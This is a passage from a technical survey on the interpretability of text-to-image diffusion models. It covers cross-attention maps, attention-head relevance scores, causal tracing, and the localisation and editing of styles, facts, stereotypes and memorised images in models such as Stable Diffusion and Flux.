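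Researchers also disagree about where the locality comes from. *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* (2024) found a local bias across image diffusion models and built a patch-based denoiser that resembles trained networks more closely than the ideal denoiser does. But the survey *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026) describes evidence from Lukoianov and colleagues (2025) that the training images can produce locality by themselves. The best linear denoiser, which depends only on how pixel values vary together in the data, is local for natural images but not for aligned faces. Imperceptible changes to the training images also altered which pixels a network responded to. According to the survey, the most accurate formula so far combines the constraints of Kamb and Ganguli with locality taken from the data.

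*Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (2026) points out that separately trained models often turn the same noise into nearly identical pictures, even when they have no training images in common. Ideal denoisers could not do this, since each would return only its own training images. The agreement holds across architectures, which favours an explanation based on the data. However, *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (2026) reports that, for networks trained on 1,000 images, changing the number of channels or the treatment of the borders changed the pictures they produced, so the data can't be the whole explanation. With so few training images, the architecture may matter more than it does in a large model.

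## How prompt words reach regions of the image

In Stable Diffusion's U-Net, the prompt influences the image through cross-attention, which computes a weight for each token at each image position. A token's weights across all positions form its map. *Attention Frequency Modulation* (2026) describes the weights at one position as a probability distribution over the tokens.

These maps are easy to misread, because the tokens compete at each position. Take a prompt of just three tokens, with invented scores (the query–key products after division by $\sqrt d$):

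| Position | Scores for "cat", "on", "sofa" | Weights after the softmax |
|---|---|---|
| On the cat | 2, 0, 1 | 0.67, 0.09, 0.24 |
| On the sofa | 1, 0, 2 | 0.24, 0.09, 0.67 |
| On the wall | 0, 0, 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |

In the first row, the exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 2.72, which add up to 11.11, and 7.39/11.11 is 0.67. The map of "cat" is brightest on the cat. But it is brighter on the wall than on the sofa, although the wall has the lower score for "cat", because no token matches the wall well and the wall's weights still have to add up to 1.

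Each cross-attention head produces one map per token at each step. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 128 of these heads, so a 50-step run produces 6,400 maps for each token, at several resolutions.

### Adding up the maps

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *What the DAAM*, combined all of these into one map per word. Their method, DAAM (diffusion attentive attribution maps), enlarges each map to the size of the picture and adds them up over heads $h$, layers $\ell$ and steps $t$:

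$$D_k(x,y) = \sum_{t,\ell,h} \tilde A^{(t,\ell,h)}_k(x,y).$$

Here $\tilde A_k$ is the enlarged map of word $k$. To turn the sum into a mask, DAAM keeps the pixels where $D_k$ is at least a fraction $\tau$ of its highest value.

Tang and colleagues generated 100 pictures with Stable Diffusion 2.0 from captions in COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, and another 100 from captions whose nouns they had swapped at random. Annotators outlined the objects by hand. The table gives the mean IoU in per cent for the 80 object classes labelled in COCO and for all countable nouns.

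| Method | COCO captions, 80 classes | COCO captions, all nouns | Swapped nouns, 80 classes | Swapped nouns, all nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture as the mask | 20.4 | 21.1 | 19.5 | 19.3 |
| STEGO (no labels in training) | 35.8 | 53.6 | 42.9 | 54.5 |
| DAAM, τ = 0.4 | 64.8 | 60.7 | 60.8 | 58.3 |
| CLIPSeg (trained on labelled masks) | 78.6 | 71.6 | 74.6 | 70.9 |
| Mask2Former (trained on the 80 classes) | 84.0 | 32.5 | 80.0 | 36.7 |

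DAAM performed well for a method not trained for segmentation, even on the odd scenes described in the swapped captions. Its lead over STEGO is partly due to the prompt, which names the objects to segment. Leaving out some layers or steps made the masks worse.

Words such as "running" have no clear outline, so Tang and colleagues asked people how well the map for each such word reflected it. The typical rating was about "good" for nouns, verbs and adjectives, and closer to "fair" for numerals and adverbs. These ratings measure only plausibility because, as they concede, the map of "quickly" could explain "running" just as well.

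The maps also differ when the picture leaves out an object. Stable Diffusion often draws only one of two similar things, such as a giraffe and a zebra. In 1,000 prompts of the form "a cake and a bus", both objects appeared 61% of the time when they belonged to different categories and 52% when they belonged to the same one. The two words' maps overlapped more when the objects shared a category, with a mean IoU of 46.7% compared with 22.9% for different categories. When the overlap was low, more than 70% of the pictures were correct, compared with at most 36% when it was high. The overlap might cause the failure, but it might also result from it. If the picture contains only a giraffe, the map for "zebra" may fall on the giraffe because there is no zebra to match.

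### Keeping the map while the word changes

Changing one word of a prompt usually changes the whole composition of the image, even with the same starting noise. *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (Hertz, Mokady and colleagues, 2022) addresses this problem by intervening directly on the cross-attention maps. This editing method served as the baseline for Concept Sliders.

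Their program runs the old and the new prompt side by side from the same noise. At each step it inserts the old run's attention maps $M$ into the new run but keeps the new prompt's value vectors $V^*$, so the new run's cross-attention output is $MV^*$ instead of $M^*V^*$. If the old prompt is "lemon cake" and the new one names another kind of cake, each image position gives the new word the weight it gave "lemon". The new cake has the old cake's shape and place on the table.

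Reusing the maps at every step can preserve too much of the original image. When Hertz and colleagues changed "bicycle" to "car" and kept all the maps, they still got a bicycle. They therefore stop replacing the maps at a chosen step, so that the new run can use its own maps and adjust the shape. If the new prompt adds words, the program copies only the maps for the words both prompts share. Copying only the map for "butterfly" kept the butterfly while its surroundings changed.

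The program can also multiply one word's map by a factor between −2 and 2, which makes a "fluffy red ball" more or less fluffy. The weights at each image position then no longer add up to 1, so the position receives more or less of that word while the other words' weights stay the same.

This is activation patching, and it gives much stronger evidence than a good match with an object's outline. The results are example pictures, though, and the maps reflect more than the words. Each map also depends on the queries, which come from the partly denoised image, so copying the maps also copies information about the old image's layout, including any part of it that came from the starting noise.

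Tang and colleagues used the same technique to study adjectives, whose maps tend to spread well beyond the noun. They kept the maps of the prompt "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed" fixed and changed only "rusty". When they replaced it with "wooden", the shed became wooden too. This would be expected if the adjective acts wherever its map is bright. However, the text encoder had already mixed information between the words, so the vector for "shed" may also have contained information from "wooden".

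### Raising the map of a neglected word

If a missing object goes with a faint map, strengthening the map might bring the object back. Chefer, Alaluf and colleagues (2023) built *Attend-and-Excite* on this idea. The user selects the words that must appear, and at each of the earlier steps the program computes

$$L = \max_{k}\Big(1-\max_{p} A_k(p)\Big),$$

where $A_k(p)$ is the weight of word $k$ at position $p$. Suppose the map of "cat" peaks at 0.8 and that of "frog" at 0.2. The loss is 0.8, and it comes entirely from the frog. The program then changes the noisy latent by gradient descent so that some position gives "frog" more weight, and continues denoising.

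Park, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Attention Head Position Patterns Can Align with Human Visual Concepts*, measured the effect of Attend-and-Excite on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They used every pair from a list of 12 animals, with 30 random seeds per pair, and computed the CLIP similarity between the picture and whichever animal matched it less well. Attend-and-Excite raised this similarity from 0.161 to 0.202, and from 0.146 to 0.197 when each animal also had a colour.

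The method changes the map only through the latent, which also affects the rest of the network. The improvement therefore shows that the map is a useful target for optimisation, but not that the weight itself brought the frog back. Later methods use more detailed targets. *AI-T2I* (2026) works on the 16×16 maps, and its losses draw each word's activations together and separate those of different words, which addresses the overlap that Tang and colleagues found.

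### Which heads respond to which concepts

All these methods treat the heads alike or average over them. Park and colleagues instead gave each head a score for each of 34 visual concepts, such as colour, material, animals and weather. They call the 128 scores for one concept its head relevance vector.

The scores count how often each concept ranks first in each head. While the model generates a picture from any prompt, the program picks one example word for each concept, such as "white" for colour. The words never enter the prompt, so they don't affect the picture. At each step, the program uses the picture's queries and the words' keys to compute each head's map for these words, then averages each map over the image. The concept with the highest average gets one point for that head. Over 2,100 pictures of 50 steps each, this gives 105,000 points per head. Finally, the program scales each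 concept's scores so that they average 1 across heads.

To test the scores, Park and colleagues weakened the heads one after another by multiplying their maps for the prompt's words by −2. When they started with the heads most relevant to material, a copper object lost its copper look after 11 heads were weakened. When they started with the least relevant heads, it still looked like copper after 71. In Stable Diffusion XL, which has about 1,300 heads, weakening the 211 heads most relevant to furniture removed a sofa from the image, but weakening the 711 least relevant did not. Curves of CLIP similarity for several concepts showed the same difference. A factor of −2 reverses and doubles the words' contribution instead of just switching it off, but both orders used the same factor, so it can't explain the gap between them.

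The scores can also be used to correct a misinterpreted word. Stable Diffusion often draws the plant when "lavender" in the prompt means the colour. Park and colleagues multiplied the word's map in each head by twice the head's colour score minus its plant score. A head with scores of 3 for colour and 0.5 for plants gets a factor of 5.5, and one with the scores reversed gets −2. They tested ten prompts that often produced the wrong meaning, with ten seeds each. People judged that the share of pictures with the wrong meaning fell from 63.0% to 15.9%. Strengthening the relevant heads also slightly improved Attend-and-Excite, from 0.202 to 0.208 on the plain animal pairs.

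A head with a high score may serve more than one concept. Each vote must go to one of the 34 concepts, even if the head responds to something that isn't on the list. The scores are still useful for choosing heads. *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) applies this idea to DAAM, which on its own gives every head equal weight.

### What a head adds to the image

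The vote uses only queries and keys, so it measures which words a head attends to and ignores what the head then adds to the image. Bae, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Dissection of Cross-Attention Subspaces in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, separated the two. If the rows of $c$ are the vectors of the prompt tokens, one head contributes

$$\Delta z = A(z,c)\; c\,W_{OV}, \qquad W_{OV} = W_V W_O.$$

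The attention weights $A$ determine how much each image position receives from each token. The matrix $W_{OV}$, which combines the value projection with the head's output projection, determines what the position receives. The attention weights change at every step, but $W_{OV}$ stays fixed, so a researcher can analyse it without generating an image.

Bae and colleagues split the matrix by singular value decomposition:

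$$W_{OV} = \sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

Each component measures how far a text vector points along $u_i$, multiplies this by its strength, the singular value $\sigma_i$, and writes the result into the image along $v_i$. To find the components for a style, the researchers compare prompts such as "a mountain" and "a mountain in Van Gogh style". They average the token vectors of each prompt, take the difference $\Delta c$, and rank the components of all heads by the size of $\sigma_i\,(\Delta c\cdot u_i)$. For example, a component with $\sigma_i = 5$ and $\Delta c\cdot u_i = 0.1$ scores 0.5, while one with $\sigma_i = 2$ and $\Delta c\cdot u_i = 0.6$ scores 1.2 and ranks higher. In the real model, too, the important components included some with smaller singular values.

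In Stable Diffusion 2.1, removing the top 15–20% of the components for a concept eliminated it from the images, while removing more than 30% could damage the whole image. Keeping only the selected components produced brush patterns without a scene for artistic styles, glowing outlines for neon light, and whole human figures for nudity. The sets for Van Gogh and Monet overlapped, so some components contribute to more than one concept.

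A larger test used prompts designed to make Stable Diffusion 1.4 produce nudity. Removing the top 20% of components lowered the detection rate from 97.9% to 41.1% on one set of prompts and from 69.8% to 18.5% on another. Safe Latent Diffusion at its strong setting, an older method that steers each denoising step, got lower rates on all the sets. Bae and colleagues argue that their method offers a competitive balance between removal and picture quality.

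A fifth of all components is a large share to call a small subspace, and removing a random fifth would have been a useful control. The images made from only the selected components are better evidence that these components carry the concept, at least for styles.

### Text and image in one operation

An MM-DiT has no separate cross-attention, so a single softmax spreads each token's attention weight over text and image tokens together. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) reports that Flux uses 1,024 image tokens and 512 text tokens for a 512×512 image. If all the attention scores were equal, an image token would give a third of its weight to the text. Text tokens also attend to image tokens, so the token that began as "dog" may later carry information about the background.

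A researcher can extract the weights between words and image patches, but only for words in the prompt. Adding "sky" to the prompt to get a map of the sky would change the picture.

*ConceptAttention* gets around this by adding tokens for single-word concepts that the user lists, such as "dragon" and "sky". The concepts pass through the text encoder and then through Flux's blocks, using the same weights as the prompt tokens. In each attention operation, the concept tokens attend to the image tokens and to each other. The image and prompt tokens don't attend to the concept tokens, so the picture stays the same.

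The map then comes from the outputs of the attention operation. Let $o_x$ be the output vectors of the image patches and $o_c$ those of the concepts. The map is

$$\phi = \mathrm{softmax}\big(o_x\,o_c^{\top}\big),$$

averaged over layers, where the softmax runs over the concepts. Each patch thus goes mostly to the concept whose output resembles its own. The ordinary map compares queries with keys, before any values have moved.

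The result is probably sharper because an output vector combines information from every source the patch attends to. A patch on the dragon's wing may take most of its information from other dragon patches and little from the word "dragon". Its attention weight for the word is then low, but its output vector still resembles the dragon concept's output vector.

To measure the quality of the maps, the study used photographs with known outlines. One set, ImageNet-Segmentation, has 4,276 pictures, each with one main object. The other consists of 930 pictures from Pascal VOC with objects of a single class. ConceptAttention did better than all 11 methods it was compared with. The strongest rivals reached these values of mean IoU, in per cent:

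| Method | Network | ImageNet-Segmentation | Pascal VOC, one class |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO attention | DINO, an image encoder trained without labels | 69.4 | 64.3 |
| DAAM | Stable Diffusion XL | 64.6 | 56.0 |
| TransInterp | CLIP | 62.0 | 57.1 |

DAAM's masks come from an older generator, so that gap can't be attributed to the use of outputs alone. The study also found the maps from outputs significantly sharper than maps from Flux's own attention weights, which is a more informative comparison.

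Like a good probe, ConceptAttention's maps show that the activations contain the location of the dragon. However sharp the maps are, they can't show that the word "dragon" put it there, because the method's tokens are designed not to influence the picture and the test images were photographs that Flux hadn't made.

### Do the weights show what the model used?

The same objection applies to maps made from attention weights. A weight determines how much of a token's value vector a position takes, but the effect also depends on the vector itself. Suppose a position gives "of" a weight of 0.6 and "zebra" a weight of 0.2, and the head's fixed matrix turns these tokens into vectors of length 0.1 and 2. Then "zebra" contributes 0.4 and "of" only 0.06, although "of" has the higher weight on the map.

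A word can still affect a region that is dark in its attention map. Self-attention can carry what one position received to its neighbours, and the text encoder may have put part of the word's meaning into other tokens. In Flux, a summary vector of the whole prompt also helps set the scale and shift applied to all tokens, and attention maps don't show this influence.

The late denoising steps are especially problematic for DAAM. Mazur and colleagues traced which earlier activations contributed to 20 image features in a four-step version of Flux. On average, the text tokens' share of these contributions fell from 89.9% at the first step to 5.4% at the last. They also found that suppressing the text features for "cat" in the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of the pictures, but suppressing them in the last two steps never removed it. Bae and colleagues cite similar evidence from U-Nets.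 *Cross-Attention Makes Inference Cumbersome in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) found that cross-attention outputs settle to fixed values early in the run.

Yet Tang and colleagues got better masks when they included the late steps. Both results make sense if the late maps match the cat because the cat is already in the image. Its patches produce queries that suit the word "cat", so the map highlights them whether or not the word still affects the image. Agreement with an object's outline is therefore a poor measure of a word's influence. This is an inference, because the two studies used different models. Testing DAAM's late maps on a single model could settle it.

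Interventions provide the evidence on the other side. Reusing the maps preserves the layout, scaling a word's map changes how strongly the word shows, and weakening the most relevant heads first removes a concept sooner than weakening the least relevant first. In *A Two-Stage Cross-Attention Circuit for Spatial-Relation Binding in Small Diffusion Transformers*, Li and Wang switched off a single head in a small model, and accuracy in placing objects fell from 0.84 to 0.35. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (2025) reports work that traced styles and facts to a small subset of the cross-attention layers. *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) also points out that, in a transformer with separate cross-attention, the prompt can reach the image tokens during denoising only through cross-attention.

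So the weights affect the picture, but a map alone doesn't show which of them did. *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026) similarly treats the maps as a useful signal for attribution rather than as true object masks. A DAAM map is good evidence of which object a word goes with, but much weaker evidence that the word produced it. Tracing contributions through the network only partly answers the question of cause. Mazur and colleagues hold the attention weights fixed in their analysis, so they can follow what passes through attention but can't explain why a patch attends to one word rather than another.

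## Where a text-to-image model stores what it knows

Attention maps show which part of a picture goes with the words "Van Gogh", but not where the model stores what a Van Gogh looks like. That knowledge must be in the weights of the text encoder, the denoiser or both. Researchers often look for it in the hope of removing an artist's style or correcting an outdated fact by changing a few weights, without retraining the model.

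### Restoring one layer at a time

*Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) adapts causal tracing from language models to Stable Diffusion by comparing three runs. The clean run receives an ordinary caption, such as "a bicycle in the style of Van Gogh". The corrupted run adds Gaussian noise to the word embeddings of "Van Gogh", the vectors that enter the text encoder, and the picture loses the style. The restored run repeats the corrupted one but overwrites one layer's activations with those from the clean run, at every denoising step if the layer is in the U-Net.

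If the style comes back, that layer's activations were enough to bring it back. The CLIP similarity between the picture and the original caption $c$ measures the effect of layer $a$:

$$\mathrm{AIE}(a) = \big|\mathrm{CLIP}(x_{\text{restored}}(a), c) - \mathrm{CLIP}(x_{\text{corrupted}}, c)\big|.$$

Suppose the corrupted picture scores 0.18. If restoring one layer raises the score to 0.29 and restoring another raises it to 0.19, their effects are 0.11 and 0.01. People judged whether restored pictures matched their captions, using ten prompts for each attribute, to set the minimum score for a layer to count as causal.

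Basu and colleagues traced objects, style, colour and action, using 560 captions each for style and colour and 168 for objects. Many of the U-Net's 70 layers, especially those in the expanding half, could restore an attribute, and the set of layers differed between attributes. The first self-attention layer restored style but none of the other three. A cross-attention layer in the middle of the network restored only actions. Most of the causal layers were self-attention layers and convolutional blocks, which is surprising because the prompt enters the U-Net only through cross-attention.

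One explanation is that, at later steps, the restored activations carry information about a partly finished painting as well as knowledge, because they come from a run that has been producing a Van Gogh since the first step. Copying them can transfer that painting even if the layer's own weights contain nothing about Van Gogh. Layers near the output should do this especially well, because their activations nearly determine the predicted noise. A further test fits this explanation. When Basu and colleagues added noise to the whole text embedding, restoring certain layers still brought the picture close to the original.

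The text encoder gave a much simpler result. It has 12 blocks, each with a self-attention layer and a feed-forward layer. For all four attributes, restoration worked only in the first self-attention layer, at the last token of the subject ("Gogh" in this example). In language models, tracing had mostly pointed to the middle feed-forward layers.

The early location may partly reflect how the corruption spreads. Each token in this encoder attends to itself and the tokens before it, so in the first block the noise in "Van Gogh" begins to affect the words after it. Restoring a single token in a later block does not repair the others.

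### An edit with a closed formula

Basu and colleagues used this location for an editing method called Diff-QuickFix. It changes only $W_{\text{out}}$, the matrix that produces the output of the first self-attention layer. For each caption to be changed, $k_i$ is the vector that reaches this matrix at the last subject token. The target $v_i$ is what the original matrix $W'$ outputs for a replacement caption. The new matrix minimises

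$$\sum_i \|W k_i - v_i\|^2 + \lambda\,\|W - W'\|^2,$$

where a larger $\lambda$ keeps it closer to the original. The problem is linear, so the solution needs no training:

$$W = \Big(\lambda W' + \sum_i v_i k_i^{\top}\Big)\Big(\lambda I + \sum_i k_i k_i^{\top}\Big)^{-1}.$$

With one pair of captions, this simplifies to

$$W = W' + \frac{(v - W'k)\,k^{\top}}{\lambda + \|k\|^2}.$$

If $k$ has length 1 and $\lambda = 0.25$, the output for the edited caption moves 80% of the way to its target. The output for another vector of length 1 whose cosine with $k$ is 0.5 moves half as far. The rank-one edit for GANs reduced such side effects by accounting for the inputs the layer normally receives, but this formula treats all directions alike. Still, Basu and colleagues report that removing Van Gogh's style left Monet's intact.

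The edit takes less than a second, about a thousandth of the time earlier methods needed to fine-tune the U-Net, with comparable CLIP scores. It can also remove ten concepts at once. To update an outdated fact, the researchers redirected "the President of the US" from Donald Trump to Joe Biden. The images' CLIP similarity to the old answer fell from 0.28 to 0.23, and similarity to the new one rose from 0.22 to 0.29.

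The same edit had no useful effect on styles, objects or facts when applied to the self-attention layers of the other 11 blocks, so it worked only in the layer that tracing had identified.

### Changing the prompt for a few layers

The result did not carry over to newer models. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, again found a single causal state in the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1, but none in Stable Diffusion XL, which combines two CLIP encoders, or in DeepFloyd, which uses the language model T5. In the U-Net of Stable Diffusion XL, only about 5% of the layers were causal, and DeepFloyd's U-Net had no strongly causal layers.

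The LocoGen test gives a few adjacent cross-attention layers of the U-Net a different prompt, such as "a house in the style of a painting", while the other layers still receive "a house in the style of Van Gogh". If the style disappears, those few layers control it. LocoGen tries every run of $m$ adjacent layers to find the smallest $m$ that changes the attribute enough.

| Model | Style | Objects | Facts |
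|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | from layer 8 | from layer 6 | from layer 6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | from layer 8 | from layer 8 | from layer 7 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | from layer 45 | from layer 15 | from layer 45 |

Two adjacent cross-attention layers were enough in Stable Diffusion 1.5, and three to five of the 70 in Stable Diffusion XL. Fine-tuning didn't seem to move these locations, since they were the same in OpenJourney, a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned on Midjourney pictures.

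In DeepFloyd, the location of this knowledge depended on the prompt. Changing layers from 6 onwards controlled who appeared as the British monarch, but for the US president the relevant layers started at 12. A map of where this model stores "facts" would therefore be misleading.

Five people compared 132 pairs of pictures made with and without the changed prompt and confirmed that the attribute had changed in 92.58% of cases. They judged only the attribute, so this figure doesn't show how much else changed.

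LocoEdit then applies a closed-form edit to the key and value matrices of the layers that LocoGen finds. It worked in Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 and XL and in OpenJourney, although the effect on style was smaller in 2.1 and XL. It failed in DeepFloyd, even though LocoGen had found layers that controlled the output. Basu and colleagues attribute the failure to DeepFloyd's T5 text encoder, in which every token attends to all the others, so information about the subject also ends up in tokens that the edit doesn't target.

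### Why the two tests can disagree

Causal tracing tests whether one layer is enough to restore an attribute. LocoGen tests whether the model can still produce the attribute when a few layers don't receive the relevant words. One of these properties can hold without the other, even in a tiny model. Suppose two layers each contribute 1 unit of style, and the picture shows the style when the total reaches a threshold.

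| Threshold | Restore one layer in a corrupted run | Change the prompt for one layer in a clean run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Style returns | Style remains |
| 2 | Style stays missing | Style disappears |

With a threshold of 1, tracing marks both layers as causal and LocoGen marks neither. Raising the threshold to 2 reverses these results, even though it doesn't change what the layers store.

Tracing covers self-attention and convolutional layers, while LocoGen covers only the cross-attention layers, where text enters. LocoGen also supplies a sensible alternative prompt, whereas tracing starts from noise that the text encoder never received in training. The two tests can therefore find different layers without contradicting each other.

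### Which blocks of a transformer carry a concept

Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, extended the prompt-changing test to DiTs, but chose the blocks differently. They first measure how much each block writes from a concept's tokens into the image. For text token $j$ and image token $i$, the contribution is

$$\mathrm{cont}_{i,j} = \Big\|\sum_h \mathrm{attn}^h_{i,j}\; v^h_j\, W^h_o\Big\|,$$

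where $h$ runs over the attention heads. Unlike a plain attention weight, this score also depends on the value vector $v$ and the output matrix $W_o$. The program averages the contributions over image tokens, prompts and random seeds, and selects the $K$ blocks with the highest scores.

To test its selection of blocks, the method gives them a neutral prompt, such as "a character walking through a desert" instead of "the Batman walking through a desert". In PixArt-α, the selected blocks receive the neutral prompt through cross-attention. Flux updates its text tokens from block to block, so the method runs both prompts and replaces the text tokens entering the selected blocks with those from the neutral run.

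The dataset covers 1,108 artists and a smaller number of celebrities, copyrighted characters, landmarks, animals and unsafe subjects. Zarei and colleagues tested PixArt-α (28 blocks), Flux (57 blocks) and SANA, a smaller transformer (10 blocks). Knowledge was concentrated in a narrow set of blocks in SANA and spread more widely in PixArt-α. In Flux, suppressing characters, places and celebrities took fewer blocks than suppressing animals.

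Styles also differed in how many blocks had to be changed to suppress them. In PixArt-α, changing the prompt for four blocks was enough for about 80% of the artists' styles. Picasso's typically took six to eight blocks, and Van Gogh's took about 12, or 43% of the network, so it is hard to say that Van Gogh's style is stored in a particular place.

A comparison with exhaustive search suggests that the contribution score is useful but imperfect. Zarei and colleagues tried all 28 windows of six neighbouring blocks in PixArt-α, including those that wrap around from the last block to the first. The best window lowered a measure of style similarity by 0.0812, and the six blocks with the highest contribution scores lowered it by 0.0700. Choosing blocks by score thus gave 86% of the best window's effect with about a twenty-eighth of the computation. The comparison doesn't include the average window's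 result, so it's unclear how much of the effect depended on choosing the right blocks.

### Layers that carry stereotypes

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FAIRFLOW*, looked for the layers of an MM-DiT that produce gender and racial stereotypes when the prompt names only an occupation. They generated pairs of pictures from the same starting noise, with prompts that named the same occupation but a different gender or race. Then, during the first 30% of the path from noise to image, they replaced one layer's output for the image tokens in the first run with its output from the second. The score was 1 minus the LPIPS distance between the resulting picture and the second picture.

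The highest scores came from layers 2, 18, 26 and 54 in FLUX.1-dev and from layers 0, 1, 3, 19, 21 and 22 in Stable Diffusion 3. Chen and colleagues call these layers semantic binding hubs. They infer from the attention patterns that early hubs set up the structure, middle hubs bring in concepts from the text, and late hubs spread them over the image. This account rests on correlations, and layer 26 fits it poorly because its attention activity was weak.

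The score has two weaknesses. LPIPS compares whole pictures, so a layer can also score well by transferring the second picture's pose or background. The prompts also named a gender or race explicitly, so a layer that responds to "female" may not be the one that makes the model draw a man when the prompt says only "engineer".

Chen and colleagues next learned a steering vector for each hub and added it to the image tokens during the same early steps. They generated faces for 100 occupations and used a classifier to estimate gender and race. Their fairness score is 1 when all groups appear equally often and 0 when only one appears. With two groups, a 90–10 split scores 0.2. The table shows the results for Stable Diffusion 3.

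| Layers steered | Gender | Race | Gender and race together |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.113 | 0.176 | 0.156 |
| Random layers | 0.430 | 0.506 | 0.398 |
| Hubs | 0.597 | 0.656 | 0.494 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that control over stereotypes is concentrated at the hubs, but steering at random layers achieved between 65% and 72% of the hubs' improvement. It also kept the pictures slightly closer to their prompts, with a CLIP score of 0.713 for gender compared with 0.696 for the hubs. Stronger steering at the random layers might have closed some of the gap in improvement. The hubs are better places to steer from, but much of the effect comes from using a well-trained vector, even at random layers.

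Another result makes it harder to trace the bias to a single place. In Stable Diffusion 3, the text tokens of a neutral prompt soon became more similar to those of the stereotyped prompt than to those of its opposite. Steering only the image tokens moved the text tokens back toward the opposite prompt. Text and image tokens attend to each other in every block, so bias in one can strengthen bias in the other.

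### What the text encoder has already worked out

The model uses part of its knowledge before denoising begins, while the text encoder processes the prompt. *Diffusion Lens* (Toker, Orgad and colleagues, 2024) shows the stages of this process as images. The method takes the text encoder's activations after an intermediate layer, applies the encoder's final normalisation and gives the result to the diffusion model in place of the encoder's usual output. Without training an extra network, this produces a picture of what the diffusion model can extract from that layer.

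They applied this to Stable Diffusion 2.1 and DeepFloyd, using every fourth layer. Common animals such as kangaroos appeared by about layer 8 of 24, but rarer ones such as the dik-dik, a small antelope, mostly didn't appear until near the last layer. Single objects emerged between layers 4 and 16, objects with a colour between 16 and 20, and pairs of coloured objects between 20 and 24. For "a cake on a cloud", layer 8 produced a cake decorated with a cloud, and only the last layer put the cake on the cloud. These findings come from prompts that the complete model drew correctly.

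In the T5 encoder, the picture of a rare animal often began as a generic animal, then became a mammal and finally the right species. In Stable Diffusion's CLIP encoder, the first recognisable picture was usually already close to the final animal.

Toker and colleagues contrast this gradual build-up with claims that knowledge sits in particular layers. Stable Diffusion 2.1 is also one of the models in which tracing found a single causal state, so both findings must hold for the same encoder. They are compatible if the first layer has to pass on information about the subject intact and later layers turn it into something the denoiser can use. Because the denoiser was trained only on the encoder's final output, the Diffusion Lens may miss a dik-dik that an early layer represents in a form the denoiser can't use.

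Padding tokens, which stand for no word, can also hold information. Programs add them to extend each prompt to a fixed length, and language models ignore them but image generators usually don't. *Padding Tone* (2025) tests whether these tokens matter by replacing either the prompt's tokens or its padding with "clean" padding from an empty prompt, using 500 prompts with ten random seeds each.

In models whose text encoder stayed frozen while the image generator was trained, the padding contained almost no useful information. With Stable Diffusion 2, pictures made from the words alone were nearly indistinguishable as a set from normal ones, with a KID of 0.02. KID, like FID, measures the distance between two sets of images. Pictures made from the padding alone had a KID of 31.09.

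LLaMA-UNet, whose text encoder was adapted to image generation, gave the opposite result. Images made from the words alone had a KID of 7.37, while those made from the padding alone had a KID of 0.48. Most of the information was in the padding closest to the words. The CLIP score was 0.30 for images made from the first fifth of the padding, 0.23 for the second and 0.17 for the third.

Flux and Stable Diffusion 3 have frozen text encoders, and their padding tokens carry almost no information at first. But the models' blocks update all text tokens, and interventions during denoising showed that the models write information into the padding and use it later. An edit aimed at the last token of "Van Gogh" can therefore miss information that has moved to other tokens. This kind of edit also missed information in DeepFloyd, for a different reason.

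### Neurons that trigger memorised pictures

The most specific claims about location concern training images that a model reproduces almost exactly. *Finding NeMo* searched for the neurons responsible in Stable Diffusion 1.4, using 500 prompts known to cause such copies. It covered the cross-attention value layers in the downsampling half and middle of the U-Net, because blocking these layers had the largest effect on memorisation.

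A memorised prompt produces the same picture from any starting noise, and the similarity is already noticeable after one denoising step. One method uses this to find the neurons responsible. It subtracts the starting noise from the first noise prediction and measures how similar the results are across random seeds. It then switches off neurons whose activation is unusually far from its average on ordinary prompts, starting with those more than five standard deviations away. It lowers this cut-off, and adds each layer's most active neurons, until the predictions no longer agree. Finally, it switches the neurons back on, first by layer and then one at a time, and leaves off only those that would restore the memorisation.

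Exact copies involved a median of four neurons, and for 28 prompts a single neuron was enough. Prompts that reproduced only the general composition of a training image involved a median of 21 neurons, and about a third involved 50 or more. Two neurons, one associated with people and the other with podcast covers, accounted for 17% of the prompts that produced exact copies.

Switching off these neurons lowered the median similarity to the original training picture from 0.83 to 0.09 for exact copies. Switching off the same number of random neurons in the same layers lowered it only to 0.80. Switching off as many as 750 of the identified neurons did not noticeably reduce the quality of other pictures.

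This is good evidence that the neurons matter, but adding four random tokens to the prompt also lowered the similarity to 0.09. The copying evidently depends on a precise, easily disrupted signal. *Finding NeMo* describes the neurons as triggers and suggests that other parts of the U-Net, such as the convolutional layers, carry out the copying.

The final step of the search can also make the set of neurons involved look smaller than it is. Suppose copying requires two neurons together, so switching off either one prevents it. The program then switches the first one it checks back on and reports only the other. Switching off the reported neuron is enough to stop the copying, but that neuron doesn't store the copy by itself. Kowalczuk and colleagues found that different text embeddings could produce the same memorised picture through different activations, which is hard to explain if a few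 neurons store it.

Artistic styles show a similar but less clean pattern. Basu and colleagues (2024) looked for neurons in the controlling layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that responded most differently to prompts with and without an artist's name. Switching off 50 of 1,280 neurons weakened the style. Switching off 100 weakened it more but also reduced picture quality, probably because the same neurons contribute to other attributes.

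### Does a successful edit show where the knowledge is?

Every target $v_i$ in Diff-QuickFix is an output that the text encoder already produces for another caption. The edit can therefore redirect "the President of the US" to Joe Biden, but it can't add information about what Biden looks like. The weights that generate his face are elsewhere, and the edit doesn't change them.

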